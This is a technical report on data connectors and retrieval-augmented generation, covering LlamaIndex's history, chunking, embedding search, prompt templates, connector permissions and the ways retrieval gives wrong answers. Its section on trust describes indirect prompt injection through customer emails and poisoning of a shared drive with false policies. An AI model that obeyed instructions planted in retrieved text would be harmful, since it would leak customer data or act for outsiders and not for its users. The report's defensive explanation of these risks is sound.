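# Data connectors for language models: how external documents are indexed, and the risks of connecting outside sources

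## What a data connector does

A data connector is software that brings content from an outside source to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The source may be a folder of files, a website, a mailbox or a service such as Google Drive or Slack. The model can then answer questions using text that was not in its training data, such as a company's handbook or this morning's messages.

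People use "data connector" in two ways. LlamaIndex's *Data Connectors*, a page in the manual of a widely used open-source library, uses "data connector" and "Reader" as synonyms for code that takes data in some format and turns it into a simple document. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the term more broadly, for connectors that retrieve a user's data and also take actions in the connected service, such as sending a message in Slack. Copying a mailbox and sending mail from it carry very different risks, so this report gives the two senses separate names below.

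### Why a model needs outside text

A language model's training data ends at a certain date. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for one of the company's strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists cutoffs from February 2025, for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, to June 2026. If a shop rewrote its returns policy in October 2026, the new rules would not be in the training data of any of these models.

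The lack of private data is a bigger problem than recency. A staff handbook kept only on a company's own computers is missing from the training data regardless of date. In *Building the data framework for LLMs*, Liu (2023) wrote that a main reason for starting LlamaIndex was that language models "inherently have no awareness of your own data".

One remedy would be to train the model further on the private text. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires access to the model's weights, which the makers of closed models do not release, and that it tends to damage abilities the model already had. OpenAI does not offer such training for GPT-6 Astra. The remaining option is to put the private text in the prompt, the input a model receives each time it answers.

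A prompt can hold only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for OpenAI's mainstream models of the GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4 period at roughly 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000. Many small document collections now fit in a single prompt, which raises the question of why anyone would still search for passages instead of pasting in everything.

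Hamilton and colleagues compared putting full manuals in the prompt with retrieving only passages from them. They asked two small OpenAI models 162 questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. The prompt held either all three machines' manuals or only the passages found by a search by meaning. An AI judge marked 73.1% of the answers correct with the full manuals and 65.4% with the search. The judge sometimes marked a model wrong for correctly replying that the manuals did not contain the answer, so neither figure is an exact measure of accuracy. The full manuals took about 248,000 tokens per question, compared with 8,400 for the search, and cost 26 times as much, at roughly 12 cents instead of half a cent. Both methods took about the same time.

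Pasting in the whole text is a serious option for a short handbook, but not as the collection grows. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so a million-token prompt costs $20 for the input alone, or about $2 if the same text is still in OpenAI's cache. A few years of customer email may well exceed a million tokens.

Long prompts can also make answers worse. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with prompts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that most made up more answers with the longer prompts. When asked about things the documents did not contain, GLM 4.5 Air made up an answer 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. The models it names are well behind today's best, so the effect may be smaller now. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites earlier work by Du and colleagues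 in which accuracy fell with length even when the search had worked perfectly, which suggests that missing text is only part of the problem.

### One question, from handbook to answer

Suppose an online electronics shop runs a support assistant, and a customer asks it, "How long do I have to return a laptop?" The staff handbook has the answer, 14 days for laptops and 30 for most other goods. The assistant can also draw on a shared drive, where staff and suppliers keep price lists and old promotions, and on emails that customers have sent to the support address.

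Data connectors usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant text in a collection and places it in the model's prompt before the model answers. The process has six stages.

1. Load: a connector opens the handbook, the files on the drive and the stored emails, and turns each into a document, meaning plain text with a few labels such as a file name.
2. Split: the software cuts each document into chunks, the passages that it will index and retrieve one by one. With luck, the handbook's rule on laptops lands in a single chunk.
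3. Embed: a model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
4. Store: the chunks and their embeddings go into an index, which the system can search again and again without repeating the earlier work.
5. Retrieve: when the customer's question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and picks out the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. Passing the best k of them to the model, five for instance, is top-k retrieval.
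6. Answer: the system puts those chunks and the question into one prompt, and the model writes a reply.

LlamaIndex's *Introduction to RAG* divides the same work into loading, indexing, storing and querying, and adds evaluation, which checks how accurate the replies are.

The first four stages happen before the customer asks anything. Tang and colleagues stress that whoever builds the index therefore has to guess where the evidence for future questions will be, and cannot yet learn whether the guess was right. The indexed copy also goes out of date. If the shop extends the laptop period to 21 days, the index still holds 14 until somebody loads the handbook again. Many products automate this reloading. According to Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, the indexing connectors for its Copilot assistant periodically check their sources for new, changed and deleted items, at a frequency an administrator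 can set.

At the last stage, the model receives only the question and five chunks, not the whole handbook. If the laptop rule is not in those chunks, nothing in the prompt indicates that the rule exists.

### Readers and live connectors

The connector in the first stage is a reader. It copies content from a source into documents for indexing and finishes before the conversation starts. The assistant calls a live connector during the conversation, either to fetch data or to act in an outside service.

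When the customer writes back, "Mine came on the 3rd, can I still send it back?", the assistant has to search the shop's support mailbox for the delivery notice, because an index built last week may not include it. The shop may also want the assistant to send the customer a returns form. Searching a mailbox and sending a message are tools, which are functions that a model can call. An assistant that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools is an agent. According to Tang and colleagues, the designer of a fixed pipeline decides in advance when retrieval happens, while an agent decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

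Microsoft sells both kinds of connector. Its synced connectors copy outside content into an index, while its federated connectors leave the data where it is and fetch it on request. Microsoft recommends federated connectors for sensitive or fast-changing sources. Rohit Bhatia (2026) announced on the company's community site that they came out of preview on May 5, 2026. Federated connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking models to outside data and tools. Microsoft's overview describes them as read-only, so a connector can fetch live data without being able to change it.

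A single connector often combines advance indexing with live access. OpenAI describes a ChatGPT connector for Linear, a service for tracking software tasks, that indexes tickets in advance, fetches current ones on demand and supports some write actions. *What is LlamaIndex?*, by Winland and Russi, shows a LlamaIndex component for Gmail with separate functions for loading, drafting and sending emails. It also mentions a wrapper that turns any of the library's readers into a tool for an agent. The same code can therefore be a reader or a live connector, depending on when it runs and what it is allowed to do.

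Two controls limit what a connector may do. A permission scope is a named right that a user grants to a connector, such as reading files or sending email. In a company, an administrator may have to grant it instead. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* assigns this task to whoever manages the firm's Microsoft accounts. An approval setting governs only whether the assistant asks before it uses a right it already has. OpenAI says that changing this setting in ChatGPT gives an app no new access, and it warns of elevated risk in the most permissive choice, which lets supported actions run without another confirmation. Anthropic lets an organisation mark each tool as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. The shop's mailbox connector needs only a reading scope to find a delivery notice. If the shop also grants sending, the approval setting may be the only safeguard against the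 model mistakenly sending an email in the shop's name.

### Who can write to each source

The customer sees one answer. Behind it are three sources with very different authors.

| Source | How it reaches the assistant | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Reader | Staff |
| Shared drive | Reader | Anyone with the shared link |
| Customer emails | Reader for stored mail, live connector for new mail | Any stranger who sends an email |

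A shared drive is harder to classify than a mailbox, which is plainly open to outsiders because anyone can send mail to it. Most of what is on the drive is internal, but a supplier can forward a sharing link, and a former employee can keep one.

Some connectors combine material written by different groups of people. OpenAI's *Intercom* page describes a connector for a customer-service platform that brings in conversations, tickets and help-centre articles together. A company's staff normally write the help-centre articles, while customers write much of the conversations. A firm that trusts the Intercom connector is therefore trusting text from both its staff and its customers.

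Access controls do little against misleading files, because they only restrict who can read a file. Microsoft's synced connectors store an access list with each item and show the item only to users who could open it in the source system. This protects the staff handbook from people who should not read it, but not employees from a misleading file that someone placed on the drive, since every employee with access to the drive is entitled to read that file.

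An outsider can sometimes also choose when the assistant starts work. OpenAI lets eligible ChatGPT users set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so anyone who emails the user can trigger one. The task stays within the permissions of the connected account and pauses if an action needs approval.

### Three questions about any connector

The wrong text can reach the model even without an attacker. The shop's drive may hold last year's holiday promotion, which gave buyers 30 days on everything, and its wording may match the customer's question better than the handbook does. In the experiment by Hamilton and colleagues, a model answered correctly from the full manuals but wrongly from the retrieved passages in 52 of 324 cases. The passages did better in 27 cases. Retrieval can lose evidence, but giving the model everything does not reliably fix the problem.

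The retrieved chunks enter the same prompt as the customer's question and the shop's own instructions. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that it acts for the content's author instead of its user. A customer email might, for example, ask the assistant for other customers' details. In a related attack, poisoning, someone adds text to a searchable collection to change the answers drawn from it. The text need not contain any instruction; a false returns policy on the shared drive would be enough. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for poisoning to work: the planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must then sway the model's answer. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which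 an attack achieves its stated goal. The goal matters as much as the rate, because getting an assistant to send mail is much more serious than getting it to misquote a returns period. The assistant can send mail only if a live connector allows it to.

Using a connector requires trusting both the program and its operator. The program often has a key to the mailbox or the drive, and like any software it can have flaws. Each known flaw gets an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. LlamaIndex's registry offers hundreds of connectors as open-source packages, while Microsoft or certified partners maintain the prebuilt ones for Copilot. The operator may also receive data. According to OpenAI's help page, once a user enables an app in ChatGPT, the app may receive relevant context from the user's conversations and from ChatGPT's stored memories of that user, and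 the app's own privacy policy then applies. If a live connector runs on its operator's server, the operator can change it after the shop has reviewed and approved it.

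## How indexing libraries prepare documents, from GPT Index in 2022

Most developers use an indexing library for the stages from loading to retrieval rather than writing the code themselves. LlamaIndex is one of the oldest such libraries still in wide use. In its first version, from November 2022, a language model summarised the documents and then searched its own summaries, without using embeddings. Embedding search replaced this method within months, but a similar approach has returned with agents.

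### A tree of summaries

In October 2022 the AI company Robust Intelligence held an internal hackathon on language models. Jerry Liu and Harrison Chase, who worked on the same team there, later started LlamaIndex and LangChain, respectively, both widely used libraries for building on language models. In *RAG Is A Hack*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Liu recalled trying to feed information into GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, and finding no tools or settled practice for having it process large amounts of text.

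Liu's first attempt was a small program called *GPT Tree Index*. In its README (the introductory file), he described the obstacle as the size of the prompt. Davinci, the version of GPT-3 he used, had a limit of 4,096 tokens. If the electronics shop's staff handbook is 10,000 tokens long, it would have been more than twice that limit.

To build the tree, the program split the text into chunks and used GPT-3 to summarise them in groups. It then used GPT-3 to summarise groups of those summaries, and repeated this until only a few remained at the top. To answer a question, the program gave GPT-3 a numbered list of the top summaries, and GPT-3 returned the number of the most promising one. The program then listed the texts below that summary in the same way, and continued until it reached a chunk of the original text.

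Suppose a collection has 1,000 short chunks and each summary covers ten items. Building the tree takes 100 summaries of chunks and another 10 summaries of those summaries. To answer a question, the model chooses one text from ten at each of three levels, then writes the answer in a final call, so it reads 30 texts instead of 1,000. All three choices have to be right, because Liu's program could not go back up from a wrong branch. If each choice is right 90% of the time, the search reaches the right chunk only about 73% of the time.

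Liu said it "kind of" worked. In a test on an essay by the investor Paul Graham, he asked what the author had done after leaving Y Combinator, the start-up fund. GPT-3 often reasoned correctly that Graham had tried painting, but then gave the number of the wrong branch. In a test on Wikipedia text about New York City, it often chose the wrong branch but still named the city's airports correctly, because it had learned them in training. A correct answer in a retrieval test on public text may therefore not depend on the search. Each query in the New York example cost roughly $0.40.

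### Why embedding search became the usual method

Liu deliberately left out embeddings, which he had worked with on recommendations at the question-and-answer site Quora. He mentioned in his README that a simpler technique would encode each chunk as an embedding and look up the chunks closest to the question. But he told Latent Space that embeddings felt external to the language model, and he wanted to find out whether the model itself could organise information and then navigate it.

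Around December 2022 he began turning the experiment into a library for other developers, and latency, cost and performance started to matter. According to an anniversary post from LlamaIndex (2023), the library added support for embeddings and vector stores (databases for embeddings) that month. The first loaders for Notion, Slack and Google Drive arrived at the same time.

Embedding search does well on all three counts because it does the computationally heavy reading in advance. Comparing a question with 1,000 chunks is ordinary arithmetic and takes far less computation than even one call to GPT-3. The method also avoids the tree's chain of choices, so a poor match in one place does not rule out the rest of the collection.

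*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, gave RAG its name. It linked a text-writing model to an embedding index of Wikipedia and trained the model together with the part that encodes questions. The libraries of 2022 and 2023 connected ready-made models without this joint training. By June 2023, Liu was describing top-k lookup from a vector database as a common way to build chatbots and question-answering systems.

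LlamaIndex's *Retriever Modes* still lists four ways to search a tree index, including one that picks branches by embedding instead of prompting the model.

### From a handbook to twelve chunks

In the current library, "metadata" means the labels a reader attaches to a document, such as a file name, an author or a date. According to LlamaIndex's *Finding Data Connectors*, the built-in reader for folders accepts Markdown, PDF and Word files as well as images, audio and video.

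A splitter then cuts each document into chunks. LlamaIndex calls these chunks nodes, and each node inherits its document's metadata (LlamaIndex, *Node Parser Usage Pattern*). A chunk from the middle of the shop's handbook therefore keeps the handbook's file name, which the shop can use to trace an answer to its source.

The standard splitter tries to keep sentences whole. LlamaIndex's *Sentence splitter* lists defaults of 1,024 tokens per chunk and an overlap of 200 tokens. The code splits text first at gaps between paragraphs, then at the ends of sentences, and uses commas, spaces and finally single characters only when a piece is still too long. It adds pieces to a chunk until the next one would not fit, then repeats the last few at the start of the following chunk. This overlap makes a passage that crosses a boundary more likely to appear whole in at least one chunk.

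For the 10,000-token handbook, the first chunk covers 1,024 tokens and each later chunk adds 1,024 − 200 = 824 new ones. Covering the remaining 8,976 tokens takes 8,976 / 824 ≈ 10.9 more chunks, so the total is about 12.

The figure is approximate for two reasons. First, metadata counts towards the limit, so 100 tokens of labels on every chunk leave 924 for the text and raise the total to about 14. Second, 200 tokens is the maximum overlap. The splitter repeats only whole pieces that fit within it, so if a chunk ends with a 300-token paragraph that the splitter kept whole, the next chunk repeats nothing.

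LlamaIndex's documentation is inconsistent about the default overlap. *Basic Strategies*, a guide to improving results, gives it as 20 tokens. In the code, 20 is the default for the library's original splitter, which does less to keep sentences whole, so the guide may be out of date. With an overlap of 20, the handbook would produce 10 chunks instead of 12, and a rule at a boundary would be more likely to be split between chunks. Setting the overlap explicitly is better than relying on the default.

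Other splitters follow the structure of the text. A Markdown splitter cuts at headings and stores the path of headings above each chunk, so a sentence about 14 days keeps the label "Returns / Laptops". Another splitter indexes each sentence separately and stores the three sentences on either side as metadata. A third computes embeddings for neighbouring groups of sentences and cuts where the change in meaning is unusually large, by default above the 95th percentile for that document.

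Each chunk has one embedding that must represent all of its text, and a 1,024-token chunk may contain the laptop rule along with rules on refunds, packaging and gift cards. Smaller chunks give more precise embeddings, but each retrieved chunk includes less of the surrounding text. When LlamaIndex halves the chunk size to 512 tokens in an example, it doubles the number of chunks passed to the model from two to four.

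LlamaIndex keeps OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as its default embedding model for backwards compatibility, but recommends newer ones. Anyone who switches embedding models later has to embed the whole collection again, because the system can only compare embeddings from the same model. They can replace the model that writes the answers at any time without doing this.

### Scoring the chunks

To find the chunks closest to a question, the retriever needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin. For a question q and a chunk d,

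cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the arrows. Two arrows in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Length has no effect, so (2, 0) gets the same score as (1, 0).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. The small model in LlamaIndex's *Redis Ingestion Pipeline*, a worked example that uses cosine distance, produces 384 per chunk, but two numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the customer's question about returning a laptop has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the index holds three chunks. The arrows for the question and the three chunks all have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing.

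| Chunk | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: return periods | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| B: how to pack a return | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| C: laptop repairs | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

LlamaIndex's default for k is 2, so the retriever passes A and B to the model and leaves C out. At the default chunk size, A and B together contain at most about 2,048 of the handbook's 10,000 tokens.

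Top-k retrieval takes the k highest-scoring chunks, even if they are poor matches. If the handbook had no section on returns, the retriever would still supply the handbook's two nearest chunks, perhaps about repairs and delivery. A developer can set a minimum score, but a score of 0.80 from one embedding model may not mean the same as 0.80 from another.

Vector stores often avoid computing every score when a collection is large. The Redis example uses the HNSW algorithm, which follows links between neighbouring embeddings towards those closest to the query. This is much faster than a full comparison but occasionally misses a chunk that a full comparison would have found.

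LlamaIndex recommends several additions to this basic search. A metadata filter removes chunks before scoring, so for questions about returns, the shop could search only the staff handbook and not the old promotions on the shared drive. Hybrid search combines embeddings with keyword matching, which helps find product codes and other exact terms that embeddings can miss.

A reranker is a slower model that scores the retrieved chunks again. In LlamaIndex's example, the retriever fetches ten chunks and the reranker keeps three. The suggested type, a cross-encoder, reads the question and a chunk together, whereas an embedding model has to process each chunk before any question is asked. This makes the cross-encoder's scores more precise, but it has to run on every candidate for every question, so it is given only ten. A reranker cannot recover a chunk that the first search missed. It also scores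 relevance rather than truth, so it may keep an outdated chunk, such as one about last year's promotion.

### How retrieved text enters the prompt

The last step before the model answers is filling in a template. LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* shows the default. The template opens with the words "Context information is below", followed by the retrieved chunks between two lines of dashes. The instruction "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query" comes next, followed by the customer's question and the word "Answer".

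For chat models, LlamaIndex puts some general rules in a separate system message, the part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions, but the chunks and the question are still both in the user's message. The handbook's rule on laptops, a paragraph from a supplier's file and the customer's own words therefore form one piece of text, with two rows of dashes separating the retrieved part from the rest. A chunk can itself contain a row of dashes or a sentence worded like an instruction, and nothing in the template prevents the model from following that instruction. LangChain's *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL* has almost the same wording and layout.

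The instruction to ignore prior knowledge has an effect. LlamaIndex's tutorial indexes a Paul Graham essay and asks GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, who Joe Biden is. With the default template, the model replies that the provided information has no details about him. With a template that also lets it use prior knowledge, the model writes a short biography. The default is usually better for a shop's support assistant, because a model trained on many shops' returns policies could otherwise give a plausible policy from another shop.

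Under another default rule, the model should never refer directly to the context it received. This makes replies smoother, but the customer cannot tell from the wording whether "14 days" came from the handbook or from an old promotion. The library returns the source chunks along with the answer, and the developer decides whether to display them.

### Detecting changed and deleted files

The index is a copy, so the library has to detect when the originals change. LlamaIndex's *Ingestion Pipeline* describes a method that stores an id and a hash for each document. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content. When the shop loads its files again, the pipeline compares each one with its stored records. It skips a document if the id and hash both match. If the id matches but the hash has changed, it processes the document again and replaces the old version. If the id is unknown, it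 treats the document as new.

When the shop changes its laptop rule from 14 days to 21, the handbook keeps its id but gets a new hash, so the pipeline splits and embeds the new text in place of the old. The pipeline can also cache the result of each processing step to avoid repeating work on the same text.

This works only if each document keeps the same id. In LlamaIndex's *Document Management*, the developer sets the ids when loading documents, and an optional setting for folders uses the file name as the id. If the reader assigned a new id at each load, or if an employee renamed the file, the handbook would look like a new document. The index could then hold both the 14-day and the 21-day rule, and a customer's question would match both about equally well.

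Deleted files are harder to handle because the reader does not return them. LlamaIndex's refresh function updates changed documents and inserts new ones, but removing a document takes a separate call. The pipeline has a stricter mode that, according to LlamaIndex, deletes stored documents missing from the latest load. If a reader returned only half the shared drive after a network error, the pipeline in this mode could treat the other half as deleted. The default tree index does not support deletion.

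LangChain keeps similar records and has the same gap. BestHub's *Syncing Vectors with Changing Documents* notes that LangChain's incremental clean-up replaces old versions of a document but leaves removed documents in the index. In August 2026, a LlamaIndex release fixed an error in its checking code, which had failed to keep all of a document's chunks during updates.

### From LlamaHub to separate packages

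Every source needs its own reader, and a small team could not write them all. In February 2023 Liu's project launched LlamaHub, a shared collection of these readers, or loaders, that Jesse Zhang had created and donated. A prize draw helped bring in more than 50 submissions. LlamaIndex counted over 100 loaders by June and more than 200 by the time of Liu's podcast interview that autumn.

According to LlamaIndex's *LlamaHub*, contributors added a reader by writing the code and a short description, adding an entry to a list, and submitting the change on GitHub, where the maintainers typically reviewed it within a day. Users could then fetch the reader by name with a single line of code. By default, that line downloaded whatever version was on the repository's main branch at the time.

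LangChain called its equivalents document loaders, and they also turned a source into text with metadata. One function converted a LlamaHub document into LangChain's format, so a developer could use a LlamaHub reader for Google Docs with either library.

In February 2024, version 0.10 of LlamaIndex split the library into a core and hundreds of integrations, each a separate package on PyPI, the public index of Python software (LlamaIndex, 2024). The company moved the LlamaHub code into the main LlamaIndex repository at the same time. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the old LlamaHub repository as archived and dates its last change to March 1, 2024.

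A firm that needs only the Google reader can now install that package without the others. It can also stay on a version it has tested, which the old one-line download did not offer by default. But fixes now arrive separately for each package, so a firm that updates the core library does not necessarily get fixes for its readers. LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* for August 19, 2026 lists new versions of more than ten readers, including Google 0.7.3 and GitHub 0.11.2.

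LlamaIndex now directs users looking for a connector to the directory of readers in its main repository, or to a PyPI search for names beginning with "llama-index-readers-". Its instructions used to start from LlamaHub, and one overview page still gives the LlamaHub website as the home of all data loaders.

### Agents that search for themselves

In July 2023 LlamaIndex also added tools to LlamaHub that let agents write to outside services as well as read from them. In one example, which uses no index, a user asks an agent connected to Google Calendar for the first appointment of the day and then has it create a new one.

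The company has since moved further in this direction. LlamaIndex's package description, *llama-index 0.14.19*, calls the library a framework for building agentic applications, and the company updated its package for MCP tools in the August 2026 release. The documentation site also has a service that lets AI agents search by keyword, match exact patterns, list all the pages and read any one of them, much as a programmer looks through a folder of files.

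An agent that lists the folders on the shop's drive, opens "Returns", searches it for "laptop" and reads the page is similar to the tree index Liu tried in 2022, since both let a language model navigate the collection. But the agent can back out of a wrong folder and try another, and today's models are far better at choosing. Liu told Latent Space that nobody should rely on models before GPT-4 for complex reasoning.

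One argument for direct search is that the agent reads the current version of a file, so it doesn't need ids, hashes or refresh schedules. The agent can also read a whole page with its heading and date, instead of two fragments that a splitter cut months earlier. If it searches with the user's own account, the source's permissions apply automatically. A shared index needs its own access rules, which LlamaIndex implements with metadata filters. If a developer forgets the filter, one user's search can return another user's documents.

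One argument for an index is cost. The shop pays once to embed each chunk, and each question then needs a quick lookup and one call to the model with about 2,000 tokens of text. An agent may make five or ten calls, each usually including what it has read so far. An index also finds text by meaning. A customer who asks about "sending back a notebook" may share no important word with a rule on "laptop returns". A good agent will try other words, but every attempt takes time and it may still miss the right ones. Scanned papers and recordings need converting to text before any search can work, and it makes little sense to repeat that for every question.

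The best method for the shop depends on the source. The handbook is short enough to paste in whole, so it needs neither an index nor an agent. Years of old customer emails suit an index because there are too many to read and they no longer change. Price lists on the shared drive change often, so searching them when a question comes in is safer than using a copy from last week. The shop can also combine methods, since an agent can use an index as one of its tools and check the original file before it answers.

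Direct search also needs live access. An agent that searches a mailbox directly must hold credentials for it while reading messages from strangers, but an assistant that answers customers only from an index doesn't need credentials for the mailbox or drive during the conversation. This is one reason to keep the index for sources that outsiders can write to, even where direct search would give fresher results.

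## Why retrieval gives wrong answers without an attacker

A model that reads the shop's handbook before answering should have less need to guess. Shuster and colleagues reported in 2021 that retrieval reduced hallucinations, the answers a model makes up. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) still described it as conventional wisdom that a model with retrieval should be safer than one without, as long as nobody has tampered with the documents.

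One test put 1,000 harmless questions from the MIRAGE benchmark to five small open models. With no documents, the models answered between 3.6% and 9.6% correctly. With documents that contained the answer, they got 82.4% to 91.9% right. When the prompt mixed a limited amount of this evidence with distracting passages, accuracy fell to between 20.4% and 33.3%, though the limit on evidence may explain some of that fall. Accuracy depended far more on what was in the prompt than on which of the five models was used, so the stages before the answer are the first place to look for errors.

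### Text that never reaches the index

Docugami is a service that breaks documents into a labelled tree of parts. LlamaIndex's reader for it gives each chunk an id, which in older code was a hash of only the chunk's text. Two chunks with the same wording therefore got the same id, and the reader kept only one of them.

Suppose the shop's handbook has the sentence "We accept returns within 14 days of delivery" under Laptops and again under Cameras. The reader would keep only one copy, labelled as part of the Cameras section. The index would no longer record that the 14-day limit applies to laptops, and a customer who asks about returning a laptop could be told 30 days, the limit for most other goods.

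NIST's *CVE-2025-6211 Detail* (2025), the US government's entry for this flaw, lists made-up answers and the loss of legally important content among the possible results. It mentions that the reader used MD5, an old hash function, but a newer one would have caused the same clash, because any hash function gives identical text the same hash. The corrected code in LlamaIndex's *Docugami* adds the chunk's position in the document to the text before hashing.

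The NIST entry mixes version numbers from two packages, describing the flaw as present up to version 0.12.28 and fixed in 0.3.1. Miggo's *CVE 2025 6211*, a page in a security company's database, lists 0.3.1 as the first safe version of the Docugami reader and 0.12.41 as the first safe version of the main package. A firm running version 0.12.35 of the main package would be safe according to NIST but vulnerable according to Miggo.

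A similar clash affected updates in LlamaIndex's ingestion pipeline until the August 2026 release. The pipeline kept only one item per document id. This worked for whole documents, but if the developer had already split the handbook, all 12 chunks had the handbook's id and only the last one reached the index. In *pipeline is throwing pydantic validation*, a thread on LlamaIndex's community site, a user reported that the pipeline had stored only the last of more than 30 chunks. The program had not crashed, and the user found the loss through a test that counted the stored chunks.

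Some readers made the clash easier to trigger. The Google Drive reader, whose code appears in LlamaIndex's *Google*, uses a file's id for every document from that file. If a PDF was loaded as one document per page, the old pipeline would have kept only the last page.

The Google Drive reader can also omit whole files. When a download fails, it logs an error and continues with the rest. When it cannot list the contents of a subfolder, it omits the entire subfolder. Developers can set the raise_errors option to stop the load instead.

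If loading failed altogether, the reader used to return Python's "None" where other code expected a list. LlamaIndex corrected this in August 2026. Judging by the changelog, the reader still suppresses the error but now returns an empty list. This may make the failure even harder to notice, since an empty list looks like the result of loading an empty folder. In the pipeline's stricter mode, either result could empty the index.

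Better embeddings or language models will not fix losses of this kind. The shop can catch most of them by comparing the number of files on the drive with the number of documents loaded, then checking that the number of stored chunks is plausible for documents of that length.

### A rule cut off from its exception

Even when a whole handbook is indexed, splitting it into chunks can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose a shop's handbook says that customers can return laptops within 14 days. After a few paragraphs on return labels and packaging, it adds that the shop does not take back items built to order. A customer with a custom-built laptop asks how long they have to return it. The chunk with the 14-day rule matches the question well, but the chunk with the exception never mentions laptops and may rank below one about packing. If the exception is left out of the prompt, the model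 answers "14 days", which is wrong but consistent with everything in the prompt.

The risk is easy to estimate. At LlamaIndex's default settings, a chunk has 1,024 tokens, and a new one starts every 824. Let s be the number of tokens from the start of the rule to the end of its exception. If the rule is equally likely to begin anywhere in a long document, the chance that no single chunk contains both is

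(s − 200) / 824

for any s between 200 and 1,024. When s is 500, roughly a page, the chance is 300 / 824, or 36%. With an overlap of 20 tokens instead of 200, it rises to 48%. With 512-token chunks and the 200-token overlap, it is 96%. The real splitter cuts at the ends of sentences and paragraphs, so these figures are approximate, but they show the cost of the smaller chunks that make embeddings more precise.

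A larger overlap reduces the risk but makes the index bigger. Cutting at headings is often better, because people tend to write a rule and its exceptions in the same section. A developer can also have the retriever add the chunks before and after each match. That would correct the answer about the custom-built laptop, but not if the handbook lists all its exceptions in an appendix.

### Old rules that outlive their replacements

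The shop extends its return period for laptops from 14 days to 21. Whether the old rule disappears from the index depends on how staff make the change. The Google Drive reader uses Drive's own file id, so if an employee edits or renames the handbook, the pipeline will still recognise it as the same document. If the employee uploads a new file called "Handbook 2027" and leaves the old one in place, the reader loads both. The index then contains both return periods, even though the software has worked correctly.

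The pipeline's settings can have the same effect. In "duplicates only" mode, LlamaIndex skips content it has seen before. An edited handbook counts as new content, so the pipeline adds it without removing the previous version. Before the August release, the pipeline printed a warning and switched to this mode whenever a developer had connected a store for documents but none for embeddings.

If the system retrieves two passages (k = 2), they can be the old and new versions of the rule. The prompt then contains two contradictory rules, and the model has no basis for choosing between them unless the text includes a date.

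Dates help to some extent. The Google Drive reader records when each file was created and last modified, and a developer can show those dates to the model or filter by them. But correcting a typo in the 2025 handbook makes it the most recently modified file on the drive. Moving old policies to a folder that the connector does not read is more reliable, and it doesn't depend on the model to identify the current policy.

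An update can also leave a document temporarily missing from the index. In the same version of the code, the pipeline deletes the old handbook before it embeds the new one. If the embedding service fails after the deletion, the index contains neither version until the next successful run.

### Limits of ranking by embedding

The retriever could still pick the wrong chunks even if every earlier step went right. One reason is that an embedding with a fixed number of dimensions (the numbers in its list) cannot support every possible set of search results, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

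Take n chunks, and suppose that for every possible set of k chunks there should be some question that retrieves exactly that set. Suppose also that the worst chunk in the set has to beat the best chunk outside it by a score of at least 2γ, so that small errors do not change the result. All embeddings have length 1. The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), then cannot exceed a limit that depends on the number of dimensions d:

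C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof compares any two different sets of k chunks. At least one chunk, i, is only in the first set, and at least one, j, is only in the second. A question that retrieves the first set must score i above j by at least 2γ, and a question that retrieves the second must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two questions' embeddings are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around each question's embedding therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it can hold at most that many small balls.

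A small shop is well within this limit. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, retrieving the top 2 of a million chunks requires at least 12 dimensions, and even small embedding models have hundreds. The minimum rises with k, to 425 dimensions for the top 100 and 3,296 for the top 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

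Real systems need more dimensions than these minimums. Weller and colleagues ignored the text and had a program adjust the embeddings directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. For 100 documents this took about 19 dimensions, where the formula gives 4. They extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for pairs from about 4 million documents. Real embedding models don't have this advantage, because they have to compute embeddings from text without having the questions in advance.

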